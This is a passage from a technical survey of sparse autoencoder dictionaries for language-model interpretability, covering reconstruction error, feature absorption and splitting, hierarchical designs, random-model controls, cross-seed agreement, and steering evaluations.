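The proof doesn't establish how large the loss is in a language model, so the researchers compared three encoders on one layer of GPT-2 small. The first was the standard encoder, the second was an MLP with a hidden layer, and the third searched step by step for the best activations on every token. Each encoder's dictionary had 16,896 latents. GPT-4o described 500 random latents from each dictionary and then predicted which new examples would activate them. The F1 score for these predictions combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

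| Encoder | Normalised error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Step-by-step search | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder reduced the error by 10% with fewer latents active, and its latents were much easier to describe, so readability and coverage improved together in this test. The test covered a single layer of a small model, and the descriptions drew on only each latent's ten strongest activations, which often make latents look simpler than they are. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt say the gap in readability still needs an explanation. The standard SAE was also an older design with a penalty on total activation, so the MLP encoder's advantage over a TopK or JumpReLU dictionary might be smaller.

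Engels and colleagues tried a stronger encoder on such newer dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. They kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with a search that picks directions one at a time to fit each activation, with the same number active as before. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part stayed almost the same. This counts against the idea that the nonlinear part comes mainly from activating the right latents by the wrong amounts, since better activations should then have reduced it. However, the search may not have found the best activations, and the directions had been trained to suit the original encoder. In the GPT-2 test, the directions and the MLP encoder were trained together, which may be why the gain was larger.

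Engels and colleagues predicted 6% to 10% of one dictionary's error from the outputs of dictionaries for the components just before it. Someone tracing a computation could use this to replace a small part of an error node with latents that have descriptions.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the opposite approach and adjusts the language model to suit the dictionary. This reduced the increase in loss that the dictionary causes by 30% to 55%. The gain is the largest of these, but it comes from making the model work better with the dictionary's latents. The dictionary still misses the same concepts in the original model.

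### Dictionaries for one domain

If frequency decides which concepts get a latent, changing the training text should change which concepts get one. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 50 million tokens of only medical questions and answers. They compared these with dictionaries trained on general text for the same models, from Google's public Gemma Scope collection.

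On medical text, the specialised dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general ones at every L0, and loss recovered was higher too. A matrix like B could predict less of their remaining error. This would be expected if the extra latents had gone to medical concepts that the general dictionaries lacked, and it supports the view that much of the linear error consists of missing concepts.

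The improvement is large compared with what a better encoder achieved on the Gemma dictionaries, but it applies only to the chosen domain, since dictionaries do worse on text unlike their training data. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every concept its domain requires, but their results don't establish this, because the specialised dictionaries still left an error that nobody has interpreted. Also, most of their text came from exam questions, which cover less than a doctor's notes or a patient's messages would.

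Unit scores alone would hardly show what the specialised dictionaries gained. In O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby's examples, a medical latent for infectious mononucleosis has an F1 score of 1.00 and one for taste sensations has 0.94. The general dictionary's examples score just as well on the same kind of text, with 0.98 for a latent that fires on "often" and 0.99 for one that fires on forms of "get".

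## How do absorption and splitting turn clean latents into partial ones?

With absorption, a general latent looks clean because it fires only on examples of its concept, but it misses the cases where a more specific latent fires instead. This can mislead someone who reads the latents one at a time, even if the dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly. Reconstruction error can't detect the problem because the reconstruction loses nothing.

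### Why training leaves a hole

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with a direction s and "the word short" with a direction w. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If we ignore everything else the model represents about a word, the activation on "sun" is s, and the activation on "short" is s + w because "short" also starts with S.

The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. On "short", both latents fire with an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty (the sum of the activations) is 2. But the specific latent could write the combined direction, (s + w)/√2, which also has length 1. It could then rebuild s + w exactly with an activation of √2, while the general latent stays off.

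| Word | Penalty with separate latents | Penalty with absorption | Error in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 (general latent: 1) | 1 (general latent: 1) | 0 |
| "short" | 2 (general: 1, specific: 1) | 1.41 (general: 0, specific: √2) | 0 |

Training therefore favors a latent for "starts with S, except short". The general latent's encoder needs only a small change to make this exception, which is to compare activations with s − w instead of s. The match is still 1 on "sun" but becomes 0 on "short".

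Training can also reach this solution gradually, because every step towards it lowers the penalty. If the specific latent takes over a fraction δ of the general direction, the penalty on "short" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

The penalty is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 when δ is one half, and 1.41 when δ is 1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *A is for Absorption*, but they don't fix the length of the decoder directions, so their penalty falls from 2 to 1. Many dictionaries do fix the length, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

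Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training small SAEs on artificial activations built from four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAEs recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general concept did not fire if the specific concept was present.

Absorption can happen even if the specific concept sometimes occurs without the general one. When this was true 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both concepts were present, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

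TopK dictionaries have no penalty on activations, but they still benefit from absorption because it frees one of the k places for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with BatchTopK. Absorption can therefore make a dictionary score higher on variance explained at a fixed L0.

### Why the unit score stays high

The usual way of scoring a latent is unlikely to reveal the cases it misses. The description is based only on passages where the latent fires, and these don't show any exceptions. The description then fails the judge's test only if one of the random passages happens to contain a missed case.

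Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in 1,000 and its latent misses 90% of the cases. About nine in 10,000 of the passages on which the latent doesn't fire then contain the concept. A balanced test of 200 passages, 100 of them non-firing, will include 0.09 missed cases on average, and each lowers the score by half a percentage point. The latent would therefore lose less than 0.05 percentage points on average, even though it detects only a tenth of the concept's occurrences.

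The score measures how well the description predicts the latent's activation, but readers often want to know how well the latent detects the concept. To measure that, researchers have to start from text that fits the concept and count how often the latent fires on it.

### Absorption in real dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues did this with spelling, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They recorded the activation on the new word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation, to recognise each first letter. Then they searched Google's public dictionaries, which have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

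None of the dictionaries had latents that matched the probes. In the sparsest dictionaries, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, so they rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Dictionaries with many active latents had the opposite problem.

In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 appears to stand for "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

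The direction that latent 1085 writes has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they set any other latent to zero. After they removed only the S component from latent 1085's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been getting the first letter of "short" from that component.

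To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues take the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fires. A word counts as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and writes some of the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

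If the probe recognises 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents miss 200 of them, and 120 of those meet the conditions, the absorption rate is 12%. No single latent is clearly responsible for the other 80 misses. The rate is a conservative estimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general latent's role. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by about layer 18 attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers.

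Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, and it varied a lot from letter to letter. Karvonen and colleagues extended the test to count partial and shared absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 on this extended test for a BatchTopK dictionary with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40.

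A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, each of which can take over some of a general latent's cases. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of seven designs, detection scores and loss recovered both generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while absorption got worse. Researchers report those two measurements most often, and choosing a dictionary by either one would have favoured those whose general latents missed more cases.

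Spelling is an unusual kind of concept, but Bussmann and colleagues also give an example of absorption that involves meaning, from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". The corresponding latent in a dictionary with 1,000 latents no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own latent.

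Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, before the problem had a name. Their one-layer model has a latent for Arabic script that doesn't fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another latent fires in exactly those places. This fits absorption, although a full test would also check whether the second latent supplies the general Arabic direction.

"Al-" is a fairly common exception. Dictionaries tend to learn latents for common concepts first, so the cases that get their own latent are likely to be common. A general latent may therefore fail on some of the most familiar examples of its concept while working on unusual ones.

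### When a latent splits

Splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent from a smaller dictionary, together covering every case it covered. For example, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks might replace a latent for punctuation. Each would be easy to describe, but the larger dictionary would have no latent for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that concept.

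Chanin and colleagues found a milder case in a dictionary for Gemma's first layer, where one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the split. They don't consider splitting a problem in itself, since the pieces are easy to find and the distinction between "l" and "L" may be useful.

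Sparsity can also merge unrelated concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time, which lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41 by the same arithmetic as before. A latent for blue squares would probably get a high unit score, even though the larger dictionary would have no latent for blue.

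Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much rearranges what a smaller one already had. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, then added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now included twice.

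Testing every combination would take too long, but a shortcut predicted the outcome fairly well. It counts a latent as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure". The smaller dictionary's squared error is 3.29 on tokens where this latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere, so the smaller dictionary does miss something there.

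The other 57% resemble latents that the smaller dictionary already had. Some are narrower versions of one latent, and others resemble several at once. For example, a latent for blue squares would resemble both the "blue" and "square" latents.

To look inside such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, or meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Absorption would produce this last component, because the Einstein latent would supply the "starts with E" direction for that name, just as latent 1085 supplies the "starts with S" direction for "short".

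The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is only partial. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's units and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the other four candidates were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. These results support the view that many latents are combinations, but they don't establish that the units found are the true components.

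Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of concepts that can't be broken down further. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and doesn't include the very large dictionaries that companies have trained.

### How reliably latents fire on similar text

The first-letter test needs a list of correct answers, which most concepts don't have. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that works without such a list. They collect 15 short passages on which a latent fires and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

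The method leaves out descriptions because, when a latent doesn't fire on text written from its description, the problem could be in either the latent or the description. In early trials, adding descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. Of 1,347 latents with a detection score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The 82 are only 6% of these high-scoring latents, although the paper describes them as "many" interpretable latents with poor sensitivity. The correlation between detection score and sensitivity was 0.24, so a high detection score only weakly predicts sensitivity.

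A latent might get a low score because GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable passages. To check, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with real examples for that latent, without knowing which kind they were reading. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than unsuitable passages.

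Sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. The decline persisted after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire, and they also found it in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, trained on two models. At a given width, dictionaries with more latents active per token had higher sensitivity, which fits the finding that absorption is worse in sparser dictionaries.

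These averages leave out 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that often stopped firing when they shortened its examples. The results therefore describe fairly common latents that depend on little context.

The test probably also misses many of the gaps that absorption creates. If a latent for female names never fires on "Lily", none of its 15 examples will feature "Lily" as the active word, and nothing in particular would prompt GPT-4.1-mini to use the name. The latent could get a sensitivity of 1 despite missing every "Lily" in the corpus. Tian and colleagues say their test works as if the description were perfect and covered nothing beyond the latent's own examples, but someone who reads "female names" will expect it to cover other female names too.

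### Can a group of latents cover the hole?

A defender of dictionaries can reply that absorption loses nothing, because latent 1085 still supplies the S direction in the reconstruction of "short". A split, such as the one between "l" and "L", may also reflect a distinction that the model makes. On this view, researchers should study groups of latents rather than expect one latent per concept. Tian and colleagues suggest this as future work, and Chanin and colleagues think that absorption might even help reveal which concepts a model treats as special cases of others.

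The reply is right about reconstruction, which is a good reason not to treat every split as a defect. But someone has to find the group of latents. Chanin and colleagues could do this for first letters because they already had a probe for each letter. Without a probe, the description "the word short" would not lead a reader to include latent 1085 among the latents for S. A researcher who has a good probe and only wants to detect the concept doesn't need the latents.

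To test how well small groups of latents work, Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions on biased data, so that it also relied on gender. They then removed a fixed number of the latents most relevant to gender, usually 20, and measured how much this improved the classifier on the intended task. For most designs, the improvement was smaller in wider dictionaries. The pattern held when they varied the number of latents removed, so it doesn't seem to arise just because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that splitting or absorption causes it.

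One mistake in relying on a single latent is to conclude that a concept is absent because its latent is off. If other latents have absorbed some of the cases where a latent for harmful requests should fire, a monitor that checks only that latent will miss those requests every time, however good the latent's unit score is.

Changing the latent also doesn't change the behaviour in every case. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B name the wrong first letter of a word by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the one for another. In the best dictionaries this often worked, but it succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. It also worked better in dictionaries with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. Absorption would explain both findings, though the experiment didn't test whether it was the cause.

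### Dictionaries that build in a hierarchy

Absorption happens because the training objective judges only the complete reconstruction, so it doesn't matter which latent supplies the general direction. Bussmann and colleagues changed the objective. In their Matryoshka SAE, each of the nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

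$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. (The full objective has a further term that revives dead latents.)

In the example with "short", suppose the small dictionary contains the general latent and only the large one contains the specific latent. If the general latent fires on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs s but not w, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. This protection against absorption depends on the two latents entering at different dictionary sizes. If both are in the smallest dictionary, absorption lowers the loss as much as before.

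Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK with the ordinary one on Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The improvement is large and the loss of accuracy is small, although training took about 50% longer. The two designs had similar detection scores, even though one had about ten times as much absorption as the other. Anyone choosing between them by detection score and variance explained would have picked the ordinary dictionary, if they had a preference at all.

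*SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives similar evidence from artificial activations, where the true concepts are known. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered those concepts best despite explaining less of the variance than other designs. They did worse at low L0, apparently because many of their latents were dead.

Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka latents still become less sensitive as width increases, despite the nested objective. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that separate training runs may not produce the same useful latents.

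A stricter approach builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent to a parent and lets it fire only if the parent does. If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", it can't be off while "short" is on. During training, the method periodically moves dead latents to parents with too few children.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Their main drawback is a large number of dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure. Each latent also has only one parent, but "short" is both a word for size and a word that starts with S. A tree that keeps one of these general latents active on "short" could still let the other fail to activate.

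A parent and child in the tree aren't necessarily related in meaning either. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for expressions of time that fires weakly wherever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fires. The political latent would look like a special case of the time latent if the two were judged only by when they fire. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept, but acknowledge that some pairs in their trees still fail this test.

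## Do high scores show that a dictionary found the model's own computation?

A latent is readable if a short description predicts when it fires. The model uses a latent if changing the latent's activation changes what the model goes on to do. High unit scores support the claim that latents are readable, but they don't by themselves show that the model uses them.

A dictionary can score highly without having found the model's own computation, because activations reflect the text as well as what the model does with it. Text is full of patterns, such as recurring words, and a dictionary might pick these up even from a model that had learned nothing. Researchers train dictionaries on such models to find out how much of a high score comes from the text alone.

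### A model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each matrix of their one-layer model. This kept the sizes of the weights but destroyed the arrangement training had produced. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's MLP activations.

Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find descriptions that made much sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

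Someone looking only at the automated scores would have concluded the opposite, because the median latent scored higher in the shuffled model than in the trained one. The shuffled model had more single-token latents, which were trivial to predict because they fired on the same token even when weakly active. Its other latents scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons, and worse than the trained model's other latents. A median can hide such low scores. Suppose 60% of one model's latents score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, while 20% of another model's latents score 0.9 and the rest score 0.6. The first model has the higher median (0.9 against 0.6) but the lower average (0.58 against 0.66).

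When Claude predicted which next tokens a latent favours, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model but only 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one.

### Random transformers of several sizes

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of five versions of each:

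| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | All weights, as they were before training |
| Re-randomised | All weights, drawn anew with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions |
| Noise control | The input vector, drawn anew each time a token occurs; the other weights are the trained ones |

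Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random latents from each dictionary and was tested on fuzzing, the test that uses highlighted tokens. The random models' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. Variance explained followed broadly the same pattern. Loss recovered can't be compared this way, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without a dictionary.

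The noise control shows that the test doesn't give high scores to everything. In a random transformer, a word has the same input vector every time, and the fixed weights transform it in much the same way, so the word produces a consistent pattern in the activations that a dictionary can find. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent fires on "papers". The noise control removes this consistency by giving "papers" a different vector at each occurrence.

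Simple algebra shows how random weights can pass structure on. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few concepts, x = Dz, where z lists their strengths and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The result is a sum of the same concepts with the same strengths, in new directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may add sparse structure of their own. In simulations, a random MLP's outputs were nearly as easy to describe with few latents when the input was plain noise as when it was built from sparse concepts. Heap and colleagues leave open whether sparse structure in transformers comes more from the input or from the network itself.

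### Where trained models differ

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models' latents were simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. This entropy is 0 if the latent fires on only one token and ln 8, or about 2.1, if its activation is spread evenly over eight.

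The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. In the largest model, the random versions' latents generally scored worse the more tokens they fired on. Only the trained version had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Averaging the scores hides this difference, which agrees with what Bricken's team found in one layer.

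Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is. The noise control's latents have high entropy because they fire on nothing in particular. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical text has an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context. Such latents are common. One of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained has over a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

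These results make readability weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. Suppose 80% of latents that reflect learning pass a scoring test, as do 75% of latents that reflect only the text. Passing the test then multiplies the odds that a latent reflects learning by only 80/75, or about 1.07. Any good reason we already had to think the latent reflected learning still stands.

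The results also don't show that a trained model ignores its readable latents. A model needs information about the current word, so it may well use a latent for "papers" even though a random network would have produced a similar one. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't establish that dictionaries capture anything more in trained models than in random ones.

In a side experiment, they trained a very small dictionary for Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as the activation has entries and four latents active per token. It explained clearly less of the variance and recovered less of the loss than their standard dictionaries, but its unit scores were similar.

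### Random parts inside the dictionary

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and makes part of the dictionary random. In the frozen-decoder version, each latent writes a random direction that training can't change. In the soft-frozen version, training can change the direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. In the frozen-encoder version, each latent responds to a random pattern, and training adjusts only the latent's threshold and the direction it writes.

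The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the latent most relevant to a concept. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Dictionary | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Variance explained (BatchTopK) | Accuracy with one latent (BatchTopK) |
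|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

In the readability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each dictionary and judged 50 activating and 50 random passages per latent. The fully trained BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. In the dictionary with the frozen encoder, roughly 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

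The researchers conclude that the usual measurements aren't enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful units. This is well supported, but their claim that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained dictionary explained significantly more variance than the baseline in all 30 comparisons, and its single-latent classifiers were significantly better in 21 of 30.

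The readability result also depends on which part of the dictionary is random. Unit scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn freely, so high scores aren't very surprising. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30% of latents then scored above 0.7, so training the encoder matters a lot for readability. It's still striking that so many latents with random encoder weights scored that well. Those weights were applied to a trained model's activations, so some of the structure they picked up could have come from the model's training.

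The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction and u is a concept's direction at right angles to it, the latent can write

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The researchers calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That is correct, but a latent at 0.6 could still represent the concept fairly well. The soft-frozen results therefore suggest that dictionaries can score well with imprecise directions, not that they can do so without learning any.

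The same researchers also tested fully trained dictionaries on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, using some directions much more often than others. All four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequently used. So explaining most of the variance doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right units either, at least when many of them are rare.

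### Dictionaries that differ only by seed

If each model had one correct set of units and dictionaries reliably found it, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain the same units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights.

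Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each latent in one dictionary with one in the other, using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M with different seeds, shared only 42% of their latents. Counting matched latents once, the pair contains about 51,800 different latents, so one training run misses many of them. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained with different seeds shared 30%.

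Latents that appeared with more seeds had higher detection scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on something unrelated. Someone who had trained only the second dictionary would have had no sign that this readable latent was missing.

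Agreement depends on the training method. Larger dictionaries and ones with more active latents shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while longer training increased agreement. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 dictionaries with this penalty had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

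A latent that appears with only one seed may still matter to the model, because each dictionary may have room for only some of the model's concepts or may divide the same information differently. Agreement across seeds doesn't prove that the model uses a latent, since dictionaries trained with different seeds could all pick up the same pattern in the text.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Bricken and colleagues matched latents across two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds. The median latent's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The researchers took this as evidence that latents are more than a by-product of one training run. But both models had learned from the same text, so the agreement doesn't show how much of the structure came from the text and how much from what the models learned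 to do with it.

### What ablation and steering add

To find out whether a model uses a latent, researchers have to change the latent and observe the effect. In an ablation, they remove it. Bricken and colleagues ran their model up to the MLP, subtracted the latent's activation times its direction at every token, and then ran the rest of the model. If the probability of the correct next token fell, the latent had been helping to predict it.

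Removing a latent can correct its description as well as confirm it. One of the researchers' latents fires on DNA sequences, but also on the punctuation before the letters in "5'-TCT". Removing this latent made the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, so the latent was useful there, even though firing on punctuation looks like a false alarm.

In steering, researchers increase a latent's activation instead. Bricken and colleagues fixed individual latents at a high value while the model generated text, and the output matched the latents' descriptions. Neither result could come from patterns in the text alone, because the dictionary isn't trained on how latents affect the output.

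Successful interventions still don't prove that a latent is one of the model's own units. Suppose later layers read the direction u, and a latent writes a direction whose cosine similarity with u is 0.6. Increasing the latent by 5 moves the activation by 3 along u, and decreasing it by 5 moves the activation by 3 the other way. Both changes would affect the model's behaviour in roughly the expected way, even though later layers read u and not the latent's direction.

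The frozen dictionaries are a test of this. The researchers copied some of the latents for one city into the model's activations for another, for example from Tokyo into Paris. They had trained a mask to choose which latents to copy. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as the language people speak there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. On the middle layer of Gemma, BatchTopK dictionaries scored:

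| Dictionary | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.55 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents these scores as competitive with full training, but an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder gains less than a quarter as much as full training, and the frozen encoder gains about 60% as much. Only the soft-frozen decoder matches full training. At a later layer, all the dictionaries scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could barely distinguish any of them from an edit that did nothing.

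Interventions that have no effect are also ambiguous, because another latent or the reconstruction error may supply the same information, as in the translation test where removing the most active latents left the output unchanged. Strong steering can push activations well outside their normal range, so it shows what a direction can make the model do, which may not be what the latent does in ordinary text.

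The benchmarks built on interventions also need checking. Chanin audited the SAEBench tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by measuring how much their results vary on a single dictionary, how well they track the truth on artificial dictionaries, and whether they distinguish stages of training. Two tests failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings. One was Spurious Correlation Removal, in which Karvonen and colleagues removed gender-related latents from a classifier of professions. Their finding that wider dictionaries did worse on this test is therefore less secure than it seemed.

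### Do better-scoring dictionaries steer better?

Even if a readable latent isn't always useful, dictionaries with more readable latents might be better for steering on average. Wang and colleagues tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To steer with a latent, they added its direction to the activation:

$$x_{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m\, v$$

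where v is the direction the latent writes, m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its maximum activation, and α is the strength. They tried six strengths, chose the best on some instructions and tested it on others.

A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any criterion makes the score 0. This prevents a latent from scoring well by making the model repeat one word endlessly. Average scores were only 0.13 to 0.17, depending on the model.

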